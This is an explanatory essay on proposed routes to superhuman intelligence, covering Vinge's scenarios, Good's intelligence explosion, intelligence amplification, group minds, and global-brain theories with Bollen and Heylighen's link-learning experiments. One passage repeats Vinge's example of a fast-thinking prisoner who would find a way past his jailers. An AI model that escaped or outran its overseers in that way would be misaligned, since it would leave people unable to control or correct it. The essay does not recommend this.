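# Computer networks, collective intelligence and biological enhancement as routes to superhuman intelligence

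## The routes to superhuman intelligence in Vernor Vinge's writing

Superhuman intelligence is the ability to solve intellectual problems well beyond that of any individual human. Most discussion of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and won three Hugo Awards for his science fiction novels, thought it could also emerge from computer networks together with their users, or in individual people through closer ties to their computers or improvements to their brains. Vinge called the arrival of such intelligence the technological singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail beyond it.

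### The lists of 1993 and 2008

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhumanly intelligent entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his timing on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

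Fifteen years later Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, had five scenarios, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced:

- The AI Scenario: people create superhuman AI in computers.
- The IA Scenario: people raise their own intelligence through interfaces with computers. IA stands for intelligence amplification.
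- The Biomedical Scenario: people raise their intelligence directly, by improving how their brains work.
- The Internet Scenario: humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
- The Digital Gaia Scenario: the network of embedded microprocessors, the small computers inside everyday objects, becomes effective enough to count as one.

Digital Gaia is the obvious addition to these routes. In an interview with Marshall, in *time will tell*, Vinge recalled that he had mentioned the possibility only in passing in 1993. He had remarked that if networking spread into embedded systems everywhere, it might seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken.

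Two less visible changes matter more for judging the claims. In 1993 Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for both networks and interfaces, in contrast to pure AI projects. By 2008 he used it only for interfaces and listed the Internet separately. He also changed the test that a network has to pass, from "waking up" in 1993 to being effective enough to be considered a superhuman being in 2008. An observer can measure effectiveness, at least in principle, without first settling whether a network has experiences.

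Vinge never gave biology a fixed place among the routes to superhuman intelligence. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) treated bioscience as one way to achieve intelligence amplification. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a talk at an AI conference, has no entry for bioscience.

| Route | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
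| Networks and their users | Listed | Listed, as the Internet | Listed | Listed |
| Human-computer interfaces | Listed | Under IA | Listed, as IA | Listed, as IA |
| Biological improvement | Listed | Under IA | Listed | No entry |
| Embedded processors | Passing remark | Listed, as fine-grained distributed systems | Listed, as Digital Gaia | Listed, as Digital Gaia |

Vinge told Marshall that all five routes would mix together, and that separating them was mainly useful for discussion. He particularly valued the IA, Internet and Biomedical routes because people stay involved in them and can hope to guide the outcome.

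### The intelligence explosion, and why many routes seemed to make it likelier

The argument for expecting a sharp break rather than a long run of useful inventions came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage Vinge quoted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

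The steps show that improvement could continue without human designers, but they do not determine its pace, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker to find. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within two years, until some physical limit intervenes. If each later doubling instead takes twice as long as the one before, ten doublings take more than a thousand years. Vinge expected the fast case, by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speed would open a similar gap over humans.

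Good wrote about a machine, but his argument would apply to anything that can produce a more intelligent successor. A network of people and computers that designed better networks would set off the same process, and so would a generation of enhanced scientists who found the next enhancement. Vinge could therefore treat such different projects as paths to one event, and their number as evidence that it would happen. In 1993 he called the existence of several means a further reason for confidence, and in 2010 he ranked the breadth of projects among the strongest arguments that the singularity was likely. He noted that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on these projects, many without knowing that they were part of the enterprise.

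Extra routes raise the chance of reaching superhuman intelligence more when they can fail independently. If three independent routes each have a hypothetical 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Suppose instead that all three require continued progress in computing, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that each then independently has a 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 39%. Adding more routes could not raise it above 50%, because they would all fail without that progress.

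Vinge's routes resemble the second case, since by his own account three of the original four depend largely on hardware, and Digital Gaia plainly does too. In 2005 he imagined a law under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, so that enormous gains in computing would produce small gains in usefulness. Such a law would hurt nearly every route at once.

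Pursuing several routes to superhuman intelligence gives better protection against a mistake about how minds work. Vinge's 2008 article, which appeared in a special issue with the essays by Zorpette and Horgan (2008) in *The Singularity*, discussed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that computation may be the wrong metaphor for what brains do. Vinge granted that this could stop the whole effort, but answered that the relevant research covers far more than formal computation. His answer has some force, because a person with better tools, or a large group with better means of working together, already has working brains and doesn't need a theory of them.

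### Intelligence amplification

That last point is the core of Vinge's case for intelligence amplification, which means raising people's intellectual abilities by joining them to computers and networks rather than building an independent AI. The idea is older than his use of it. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that engines had for over a century given people physical power far beyond that of their own muscles, and he saw no reason why machines could not do the same for intellectual power. He had in mind a machine that would itself solve problems beyond the human intellect. The computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider, in 1960, and Douglas Engelbart, in 1962, gave people the central role instead. Licklider hoped for a tight coupling of brains and computers, and Engelbart for tools and methods that would help people understand complex problems sooner and solve them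 better.

Like Licklider and Engelbart, Vinge saw computers as a way to amplify human intelligence. He thought this was already happening, mostly unrecognised by the people doing it, because every improvement in finding and communicating information adds something to natural intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He proposed projects that an ordinary computer science department could take on, including chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and decision-support software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He also wanted local networks that would make human teams "more effective than their component members", and wider use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and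 might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge considered it very likely that intelligence amplification was a much easier route than pure AI. An AI project has to find out what human minds are and then build machines that reproduce all of it, whereas an amplification project adds to a mind that already works, in which evolution has solved the hardest development problems. Vinge offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural, for something new developing on top of something that already functions. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which organisms live together to their common benefit, is the great driving force of evolution.

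Vinge's argument is good on how easily amplification can start, but weaker on how far it can go. Intelligence tests are built for one unaided person, so a perfect score with a workstation shows that the pair has outgrown the test, but not whether it can solve problems that nobody could solve before. The human component also improves more slowly than the rest. Vinge conceded in 2010 that the human side of any network consists of a few billion people, however good the connections are, and that the machine side has much more room to improve. An approach can therefore be easier to start and still reach superhuman intelligence second. Developments since 1993 are better evidence than the argument of whether amplification proved easier than AI.

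Brain-computer interfaces pass signals directly between nerve tissue and a machine. They fall between improving individuals and networking them, since a brain with a fast link to a computer could also have a fast link to other brains. In 1993 Vinge thought low-speed links were feasible, because people learn flexibly enough that the electrodes might not need exact targets. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely, which required a detailed knowledge of the architecture of vision that nobody yet had. Adding a new channel without taking over an existing sense looked harder still. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was still forming,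 an idea to try first in animals. Fifteen years later, Zorpette and Horgan described monkeys that had learned to control robotic arms through chips in the motor cortex. Precise work on neurons still required holes in the skull, with a risk of infection and brain damage, and one researcher in the field said that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories. Vinge saw the main benefit of such links as a change in what counts as one mind. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate so much faster than speech or writing allows that they could copy and merge pieces of a self.

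### What "superhuman" can mean

Vinge distinguished two grades of superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. His example was a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so has about 2,700 years of thought for each day that passes outside. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed. He could not describe it exactly, but he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He believed that most speculation dealt with weak superhumanity, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

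The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a finer distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. The speed form corresponds to Vinge's weak grade of superhuman intelligence, and the quality form corresponds roughly to his strong grade. The collective form matches neither grade, although Vinge guessed that a strongly superhuman being would have very competent minds among its parts.

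Networks and groups correspond to the collective form of superintelligence, which has limits that the other forms lack. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, compares collectives with a single fast mind. A collective gains only where people can split a task into parts and work on them in parallel, and its members must spend effort communicating. Someone who thought and worked ten times faster would find a fact on the Internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A group does have more varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could in principle try different approaches one after another. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others, so a collective's weakness at some task need not be permanent. A collective that is poor at indivisible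 problems might still be good at building a machine that solves them, since that work can be divided.

Superhuman intelligence is not new if the standard is a single person. Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and large firms routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do alone. Three thresholds help distinguish ordinary cooperation from what Vinge was predicting.

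- **The best-member threshold.** A group passes it by doing better on a problem than its most able member would do alone. Beating the average member is easier and does not count.
- **The organisation threshold.** A group passes it by doing better than the best existing human organisations, such as leading laboratories, companies and scientific collaborations.
- **The self-improvement threshold.** A group passes it by using its abilities to speed up its own improvement, so that each gain brings the next one sooner. Good's explosion requires this.

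A group can meet one of these thresholds without meeting another. A small software team that builds itself better tools, then uses them to build still better tools faster, meets the self-improvement threshold for a while without coming near the organisation threshold. A large research collaboration may be the best organisation in its field yet improve no faster than it did a decade ago.

In all three definitions, the members of a group may be people, AI agents, or both. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through the many steps of a task someone has given it. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write, and work through problems in words.

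## The case that the Internet and its users will form a superhuman mind

Most people who think the Internet will lead to superhuman intelligence expect it to come from people and machines together, not from servers thinking by themselves. They argue that billions of people who can find each other, pool their knowledge and act jointly through computers will solve many problems that no individual could, and that whatever does this should count as one mind.

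Vinge's 1993 suggestion that computer networks and their users might "wake up" has two possible meanings. It could mean that a network solves problems well enough to count as a superhuman being, or that the network itself has experiences, in addition to those of its users. Either could happen without the other. For example, a worldwide collaboration might solve problems brilliantly without having any experiences of its own.

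### What Vinge meant by waking up

Vinge mostly argued for effectiveness, and his 2008 wording made it the explicit test. His 1993 example, USENET, also concerned effectiveness. USENET was a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the Web, and Vinge thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the edge its "group mind" gave the people who maintained them. He also proposed treating a networked team as a "combination organism", with new rules of order to keep it focused on the problem and to separate members' expertise from their egos. The magazine version of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, changed the single "entity" that networks might become to "entities", which allows for many such minds at once.

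Vinge went further in some passages, speculating about what such a mind might be like. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he asked what would follow if the Internet itself attained "unquestioned life and intelligence". In 1993 he had imagined a self-awareness that grows or shrinks to fit the problem, and had admitted that an Internet waking up along with all humanity could look like a nightmare. His reasons for expecting such a mind, however, concern what networks and their users can do.

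The effectiveness reading makes a superhuman mind hard to confirm, as Vinge accepted. In his 2008 article, he thought the Internet Scenario was the most likely of the five to leave people arguing about whether the singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue, had asked Google's Peter Norvig in 2007 whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. His answer is weak evidence against a mind hidden in the machines, but almost no evidence against a mind made of the machines and their users, which nobody would find by inspecting servers. Testing for that kind of mind would require comparing what the network achieves with what the best existing organisations achieve.

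### Group minds

By 2012 Vinge thought networks plus humanity was the path to the singularity that was most obviously a big win. He set out the idea in "Group Minds", a talk at Singularity University. His host, Templeton (2012), explained in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that Vinge meant the technologies that let ordinary people work together on problems faster and on a larger scale than before. The idea was attractive because this was already happening, and two years earlier Vinge (2010) had called people plus the cloud "already evidence of radical intellectual change". Templeton also reported Vinge's view that tools which use elements of AI to combine human thinking are a path more likely to be benign.

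Vinge compared group minds to animals that swim in the sea of modern civilisation, and he classified them by their traits. A group mind may form from the bottom up or be created from the top down. Its goal may be very broad or narrow, as in crowdsourcing, where an organiser gives a task to a large number of volunteers or paid workers. Its size ranges from two members to seven billion, then the population of the world, and its lifetime from seconds to "forever", which he jokingly set at ten years. Groups also differ in how fast they can change their goals and tactics, and in how fast they respond, from microseconds to days. Their governance may be democratic, emerge without design, or depend on a charismatic leader, though commercial services were the most common form at the time. He allowed for puppetry, in which one group runs another, and for networks whose members don't know they belong.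 He also classified groups by malignancy, meaning whether they harass people, steal, kill or blow things up.

An outsider could in principle observe all these attributes, and none of them concerns what the group feels. Vinge's classification uses the word "mind" so loosely that two people with telephones would qualify. Most group minds in his sense are therefore not superhuman, and only some of the large ones could be.

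Vinge was most specific about how this would work in an earlier talk on technology and new forms of populism (Vinge, 2010). He described pools of analysts who would give real-time guidance to a single user or a small team, such as the managers of a nuclear power plant. Such a pool would need a modern equivalent of the rules of parliamentary debate to coordinate analysts who disagree, and procedures for quickly swapping groups of specialists in and out. At the largest scale, it would also need a way to allocate everyone briefly available among all the teams that want help. Vinge conceded that he had introduced these technologies in his novel *Rainbows End* with "vague handwaving". The procedures are the hard part, because deciding which of a million experts should be heard is harder than connecting them.

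In 2012 Vinge asked what common sense might become in groups with this kind of computer support. People would have personal aides to supplement what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2, the fast intuitive and slow deliberate modes of thought. Someone with a personal question would automatically receive a statistical analysis of worldwide data. Vinge concluded that, on the whole, this would strengthen human intelligence rather than suppress it, making the public "the most powerful intellectual player of 2013-2019". But he worried that people would hand over moral responsibility along with the calculations, that the companies running top-down services could abuse them, and that losing the automation would be a disaster.

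Those years have passed, and the forecast looks premature at best. Vinge gave no measure of intellectual power to check it against. The forecast also depended on the aides, and by 2019 few people could ask a machine a personal question and get a sound analysis of the world's data.

Vinge's two main fears were about what connected publics might do. He used "broad populism" to mean tens of millions to billions of serious participants drawn from a wide range of humanity. He thought it could be more inclusive than past populisms, because networks immediately reward constructive contributions, for example with an answer to a question or a deal, and create shared interests between hostile groups. A nationalistic group mind in one large country would lack that breadth. Vinge thought governments might encourage one by putting up network barriers, and might then find that it dominated the policies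 they had started with.

He also feared sabotage. He described technology as a race between Makers and Breakers, in which the Breakers are few but have the easier job, and some of them destroy good work just because they can. Around 2000 he would have expected such people to cripple something like Wikipedia, and its success made him more optimistic. He thought a broad, good-natured populism might be the only thing with both the wide outlook and the attention to detail needed to give the Makers an edge.

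### The limit on the human side

Vinge remarked in 2010 that machines have more room to improve than the human side, which consists of a few billion people. This point deserves more weight than he gave it, because human attention is finite. Seven billion people awake for sixteen hours a day have 112 billion waking hours between them. A better network can reduce how much of that time is wasted, but it can't increase the total.

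Suppose that a quarter of humanity takes part in a network, and that people and machines contribute equally to what it achieves. Recruiting everyone else would multiply the human contribution by four, but this can happen only once. Ten doublings would multiply the machine contribution by 1,024. If the contributions simply add up, the human share would then fall from half to about 0.4%, which would make this route close to the AI route.

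If machines cannot replace the human work, people remain part of the system, but their speed limits progress. If a problem needs 90 hours of machine work followed by 10 hours of human judgement, even infinitely fast machines would only cut the total from 100 hours to 10, a tenfold gain.

Vinge still hoped that on this path something like humanity could guide further progress. The numbers don't rule that out, because choosing a direction takes far less effort than doing the work. In the same notes he paraphrased the writer David Brin's picture of the brain joined to computers, in which the machine part supplies processing power and the organic part supplies desires and goals. People could then do a small share of the work and still have a large influence over its purpose. But they would need to understand the results well enough to tell whether the machines were serving that purpose, which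 becomes harder as the machines do more.

### Stock's Metaman

In 1993, the year of Vinge's NASA paper, Gregory Stock published *Metaman*, which claims that humanity and its creations are already "truly a living entity". Stock called this entity a superorganism, meaning a community of organisms so closely tied together that it is a single living being. The idea is related to the "global brain" of Peter Russell and Francis Heylighen, and Vinge cited the book as an account of the largest group mind.

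Stock's argument rests on a pattern in evolution. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *Metaman*, listed the three earlier steps: chemicals formed primitive bacteria, bacteria combined into more complex cells, and those cells combined into multicellular organisms. Stock thought people were now combining into the next kind of organism, Metaman. He counted machines as part of it, just as shells and teeth are part of an animal: they are not alive, but its cells made them and built them into its body. He identified Metaman's brain with the networks of science, government and business, because together they sense the world, interpret it and respond. On that basis he wrote that Metaman already "thinks". He thought consciousness might evolve later, once Metaman's records are electronic and its picture of itself is fuller. So he held that the effectiveness reading was already true and the consciousness reading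 was possible.

The pattern makes a further step conceivable but doesn't show that one has happened. An animal's cells almost all share the same genes and cannot leave, so they have little to gain by competing with the body. People have separate interests and can withdraw their cooperation. Sensing, interpreting and responding is also a weak test of thought, since a thermostat nearly passes it. The speed at which civilisation changes itself is Stock's better evidence for a superhuman intellect. Civilisation can test designs as models before building anything, whereas natural selection has to work on living creatures. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who found Stock's book convincing, estimated that this makes civilisation's changes perhaps a million times faster (Moravec, in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*).

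Haygood (1995), in *Gregory Stock. METAMAN*, objected that Stock had collected facts to support particular points without examining the forces that would interfere with his concept. Another reviewer, Patric Hedlund, pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia and doubted that Metaman's awareness would be enough to stop it from destroying itself. Publishers Weekly called *Metaman* "supremely optimistic".

Stock seems never to have answered Haygood directly. His book comes closest to a reply when it stresses how robust Metaman is. Moravec reported that Stock thought Metaman could survive continent-wide plagues, wars and famines, but objected that a single organism has no backup. Moravec thought global depressions, speculative bubbles and widespread utility failures hinted at breakdowns that might start inside the system, and said he would feel more confident once there were several Metamen across the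 solar system. Robustness doesn't meet Haygood's objection either, because a civilisation may survive a war between its parts and still fail to act as one being. Vinge's nationalistic group minds and Breakers are examples of the counter-forces that Stock passed over.

### Kelly's four levels

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, wanted a version of the idea that evidence could refute. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, a web essay from October 2008 or later, he hypothesized that all the computing devices connected online form "a superorganism of computation with its own emergent behaviors", which he called the One Machine. His definition excludes people, though they supply much of what the machine learns. Kelly split the claim into four levels, which he also took to be stages of development.

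| Level | Kelly's evidence | Kelly's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I. Manufactured superorganism | A clear boundary, since a device is inside while it is online; growth of close to 66% a year | More growth, with energy use per kilogram approaching that of a living organism |
| II. Autonomous | Feedback that regulates traffic; traffic patterns that look similar at every scale | More of both within a decade, and traffic management that is more autonomous |
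| III. Autonomous and smart | Google learning to spell and translate from its users; large firms seeking cheap energy, money and talent | More languages, more questions answered, more money handled; harder to turn off |
| IV. Autonomous and conscious | Nothing firm | An active map of itself and a sense of "otherness" |

Kelly suspected that the One Machine had passed through levels I and II and was entering level III. He compared level III to a rat, which is smart but presumably has little self-awareness, so he too treated effectiveness and consciousness as separate.

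The evidence gets weaker at higher levels. Level I is close to a description of the Internet. For level II, Kelly relied on the change from telephone traffic, which follows a fairly regular statistical pattern, to data traffic, in which bursts look alike at every scale. Earthquakes also follow a scale-free pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that a system governs itself. At level III, Google's managers chose to build power plants near cheap energy, so the example shows a company pursuing its interests. Kelly's predictions for that level have largely come true, but they also follow from expecting technology companies to prosper. For level IV, he mentioned a 2002 analysis of some 300 million packets, the units in which data travels. About 5% of the malformed packets had no known origin, and he suggested that such a packet could be a signal the network itself had created. An undiscovered bug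 would explain these packets at least as well. The prediction of a self-map is more useful, because an ordinary network doesn't need a single map that covers all of it and controls its behaviour.

### Organisations as existing group minds

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we already have superintelligences in the form of group minds. He argues that human minds evolved largely to work well in bands of 20 to 50 foragers, and that people now also belong to many kinds of larger group mind. Firms and governments have formal structures, while academic disciplines are specialised communities that need less structure. He also describes "mobs", which are loose, sometimes global communities held together by gossip and status.

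A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, makes a similar case for organisations together with their information technology. It argues that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are powerful at getting what they prefer. The post reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, then a leading figure in AI safety research, that organisations are less versatile than human beings. This is a fair objection for a car company, but it is much weaker for the whole Internet and its users, who between them can do whatever any connected person can do. The problem for the Internet is that it mostly lacks the coordination a car company has.

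Hanson argues that large groups reason mostly in parallel, while a person reasoning consciously goes one step at a time. So nobody can take a mob through a series of questions until it admits that two of its answers conflict. Its members also gain more from convincing each other that they are wise and loyal than from being right, so they rarely consider that their shared position might be wrong. Formal organisations can hold a discussion, but mostly through the few people at the top, and subordinates are reluctant to bring them bad news.

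Hanson thinks that over recent decades influence has moved from formal organisations towards the mob mind of a worldwide elite. If he is right, wider connection can make humanity worse at correcting its mistakes even as it becomes better informed. He favours prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts, because bettors who are wrong lose money even if the crowd agrees with them. These markets would give a large network some of the discipline that Vinge wanted from his rules for analysts, at least on questions whose answers eventually become known.

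## The global brain from Peter Russell to Francis Heylighen

The global brain is the hypothesis that humanity, its computers and the network between them form, or will form, one distributed intelligence. Researchers working on it have looked for mechanisms by which the whole Internet could learn. Stock's Metaman is one version of the hypothesis, and Kelly's One Machine is closely related. Peter Russell popularised the name in the early 1980s, and Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher at the Free University of Brussels, later tried to turn the metaphor into something people could program and test.

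### Three older ideas

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen sorts the earlier thinkers into three groups. Organicists treat society as a living thing, encyclopedists want to gather all knowledge into one system, and emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness to arise.

In *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896), the organicist philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that society is an organism because it grows, becomes more complex as it grows, outlives its parts and makes them increasingly dependent on each other. But he did not think it had a brain. He wrote that consciousness sits in one small part of a higher animal's body, whereas every part of a society has some. Heylighen criticizes organicism for playing down conflict and tending to defend the existing order. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, told the plebeians that the hands should not rebel against the rest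 of the body.

Paul Otlet, the Belgian who founded what is now information science, designed a system of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything as it happened and let anyone read any part of it from an armchair, on an individual screen. In *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells similarly proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, with a large staff to keep an index of human knowledge up to date. He thought it would give humanity a common understanding and lead to peace. Much of what Otlet and Wells wanted now exists, but it has not brought peace. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to their world memory but is still far from an active brain.

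Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist, Jesuit priest and emergentist, believed that consciousness increases with complexity, and so with the number of connections between parts. He expected the human brain to be followed by the noosphere, a worldwide network of thought that would become a kind of "super-consciousness". Vidal (2021) calls the global brain almost synonymous with the noosphere. Heylighen suspects emergentists of wishful thinking, because they assume that enough communication will produce a global mind but don't explain how.

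### Russell's ten billion

Russell (1983), a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, at least offered a reason to expect the change soon. His book *The Global Brain* had come out in London a year earlier as *The Awakening Earth*. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) summarised his argument that new levels of organisation have appeared in evolution when about ten billion units came together in a tight but flexible way. A simple cell such as the bacterium *E. coli* has roughly that many atoms, and the human cortex, which handles perception and thinking, has roughly that many cells. World population was 5.7 billion in 1994 and growing, so humanity seemed close to the threshold.

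These counts are rough. A bacterium with a volume of one cubic micrometre would contain about 100 billion atoms if it were all water, ten times Russell's number, and an animal cell ten micrometres across has about 500 times that volume. Heylighen objected that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so world population will not soon match it. His objection is weaker than it seems, because his figure covers the whole brain, while the comparison that Mayer-Kress and Barczys reported used only the cortex. A bigger problem is that Mayer-Kress and Barczys considered a population of 5.7 billion close enough to the threshold because it was within a factor of ten. By that standard, humanity was already close enough around 1800, when it reached one billion.

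Russell's choice of examples matters even more than the counts, because going from atoms to a cell to a brain skips most of the transitions that biologists study. The complex cells of animals and plants descend from a merger of just two partners, in which one microbe came to live inside another. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about a thousand cells, 302 of them neurons, and a honeybee colony has tens of thousands of members. A new level of organisation therefore doesn't require ten billion units. Nor is that number enough to produce an intelligent one, since a human liver has well over ten billion cells in close contact and doesn't think.

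Russell's other analogy does concern how the units interact. In *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter from a later edition of the book, he describes two phases in the growth of an embryo's brain. Starting eight weeks after conception, nerve cells multiply rapidly for about five weeks. Then the cells start connecting, and by adulthood many of them have direct links to as many as a quarter of a million others. Russell sees humanity following the same course, with population growth slowing while telecommunications link people together. But natural selection shaped how brains wire themselves over many generations of animals whose survival depended on the results. There have been no generations of global brains, so nothing has selected the connections between people for making humanity think.

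Mayer-Kress and Barczys extended Russell's idea by counting computers as active processors alongside people. They predicted that brief bursts of synchronised activity would appear in the network, because in a brain such bursts seem to bind separate features into one perception. This is a poor test, since millions of people looking up the same news story would also produce such a burst. They also estimated that a network of people could need as few as five to ten phone calls to find an answer that only one person in the world knows, if everyone has between ten and a hundred acquaintances to ask. The arithmetic works, because 100⁵ and 10¹⁰ are both ten billion, but the estimate assumes that acquaintances never overlap and that each caller guesses the right person to try next. Guessing correctly is the hard part, and a network that could reliably send each question the right way would already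 be quite intelligent. Heylighen worked on a problem close to this one.

### Turchin's metasystem transition

Heylighen thought the emergentists had not explained how and why a new level of organisation forms. He took much of his answer from the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin, whose book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) introduced the metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new level of shared control and form a larger system. The origin of multicellular organisms is an example. Single-celled organisms divide whenever conditions suit them, but in a healthy animal, signals from other cells restrain division. Turchin predicted that people would eventually form a global superbeing and communicate through direct connections between their nervous systems.

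Russell's numbers do not measure shared control, which is hard to achieve because free riders take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. According to Heylighen, most biologists consider transitions to shared control rare for this reason, and he accepted that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

With the social scientist Donald T. Campbell, Heylighen proposed a partial solution in 1995. People in close communication tend to adopt the majority's beliefs and morals. A free rider is usually a minority of one and comes under strong pressure to conform, so each group settles on its own shared rules. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then outcompete the others, and cooperation spreads along with communication. This may well explain how cooperative societies grew. It gives less support to the last step, from large societies to a single global system, because a system that includes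 everyone has no rivals and competition can no longer weed out bad rules.

Heylighen also argued that the Web removes much of the temptation to free-ride, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up and a system that learns from people's browsing requires no extra effort from them. This argument doesn't address people who contribute false information, and anyone who profits from visits to a website has a reason to fake them.

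### A web that learns from its users

Turchin had also described the evolution of the nervous system as a series of metasystem transitions, and in 1996 Heylighen argued that the Internet was going through similar ones. In 2000 he explained the idea in *The Global Brain FAQ* on the Principia Cybernetica Web. The Web already works like an associative memory, with links in place of mental associations, but a brain can also learn and think. The Web would learn by strengthening the links people use often, and think by using those links to find combinations nobody had considered.

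*Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) described how a network of linked pages could learn from its users. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen adapted a principle associated with the psychologist Donald Hebb, that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at nearly the same time. In their version, the link between two pages grows stronger when a user visits one soon after the other. Each link has a numerical strength, which changes according to three rules. Under the frequency rule, a user who moves from page A to page B adds 1 to the link from A to B. Under the symmetry rule, the same move adds 0.3 to the link from B back to A. Under the transitivity rule, a user who goes from A to B and then to C adds 0.5 to the link from A to C.

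One user's path from A to B to C therefore has these effects:

| Move | Link that gains | Rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | A to B | Frequency | 1 |
| A to B | B to A | Symmetry | 0.3 |
| B to C | B to C | Frequency | 1 |
| B to C | C to B | Symmetry | 0.3 |
| B to C | A to C | Transitivity | 0.5 |

The link from C to A gains nothing, because symmetry only rewards the reverse of a link that someone has followed.

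In the experiments, all the links started with random strengths below 0.01, so a single visit could reorder a page. After this one path, B is at the top of A's list with a strength of about 1, and C is second with about 0.5. If the next person at A goes straight to C, that link rises to about 1.5 and overtakes the link to B. Someone who takes this shortcut and continues to D adds 0.5 to a link from A to D, so a long path can eventually shrink to a single step.

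Symmetry and transitivity can also connect pages that link to the same page. Suppose "doctor" and "nurse" both link to "hospital". Visits to "hospital" from "nurse" build up a link back to "nurse". Someone who then goes from "doctor" to "hospital" to "nurse" creates a link from "doctor" to "nurse". Some of these new links will be useless, and since no rule weakens a link, a useless one moves down the list only when others overtake it.

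### The experiments with English nouns

Bollen and Heylighen tried the rules on a small network that anyone on the Internet could use. Its pages were the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. Each participant began at a random noun, saw ten others in order of link strength, and picked the one most strongly associated with it, which became the next page. If none seemed right, the participant could call up the next ten. They ran the experiment twice, three months apart, with new random link strengths each time. In each run, more than 600 volunteers made about ten choices each, some 6,000 in total. Only the second run used the symmetry rule.

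The network quickly began to link related words. At first, the list for "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the whole network, "thought" and "idea" were at the top, and after 4,200 the next three were "knowledge", "view" and "education". By 2,500 choices, most nouns had connections to large groups of related words. Bollen and Heylighen found nine such groups in the second network, which together contained just over half of the nouns. One group was about time, with "century", "evening" and "week", and another was about control, with "authority" and "power". The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the starting strengths and the volunteers were different. At least six of the 20 strongest links gained their first rewards from transitivity or symmetry, before people began to choose them, so the rules did more than record popular choices.

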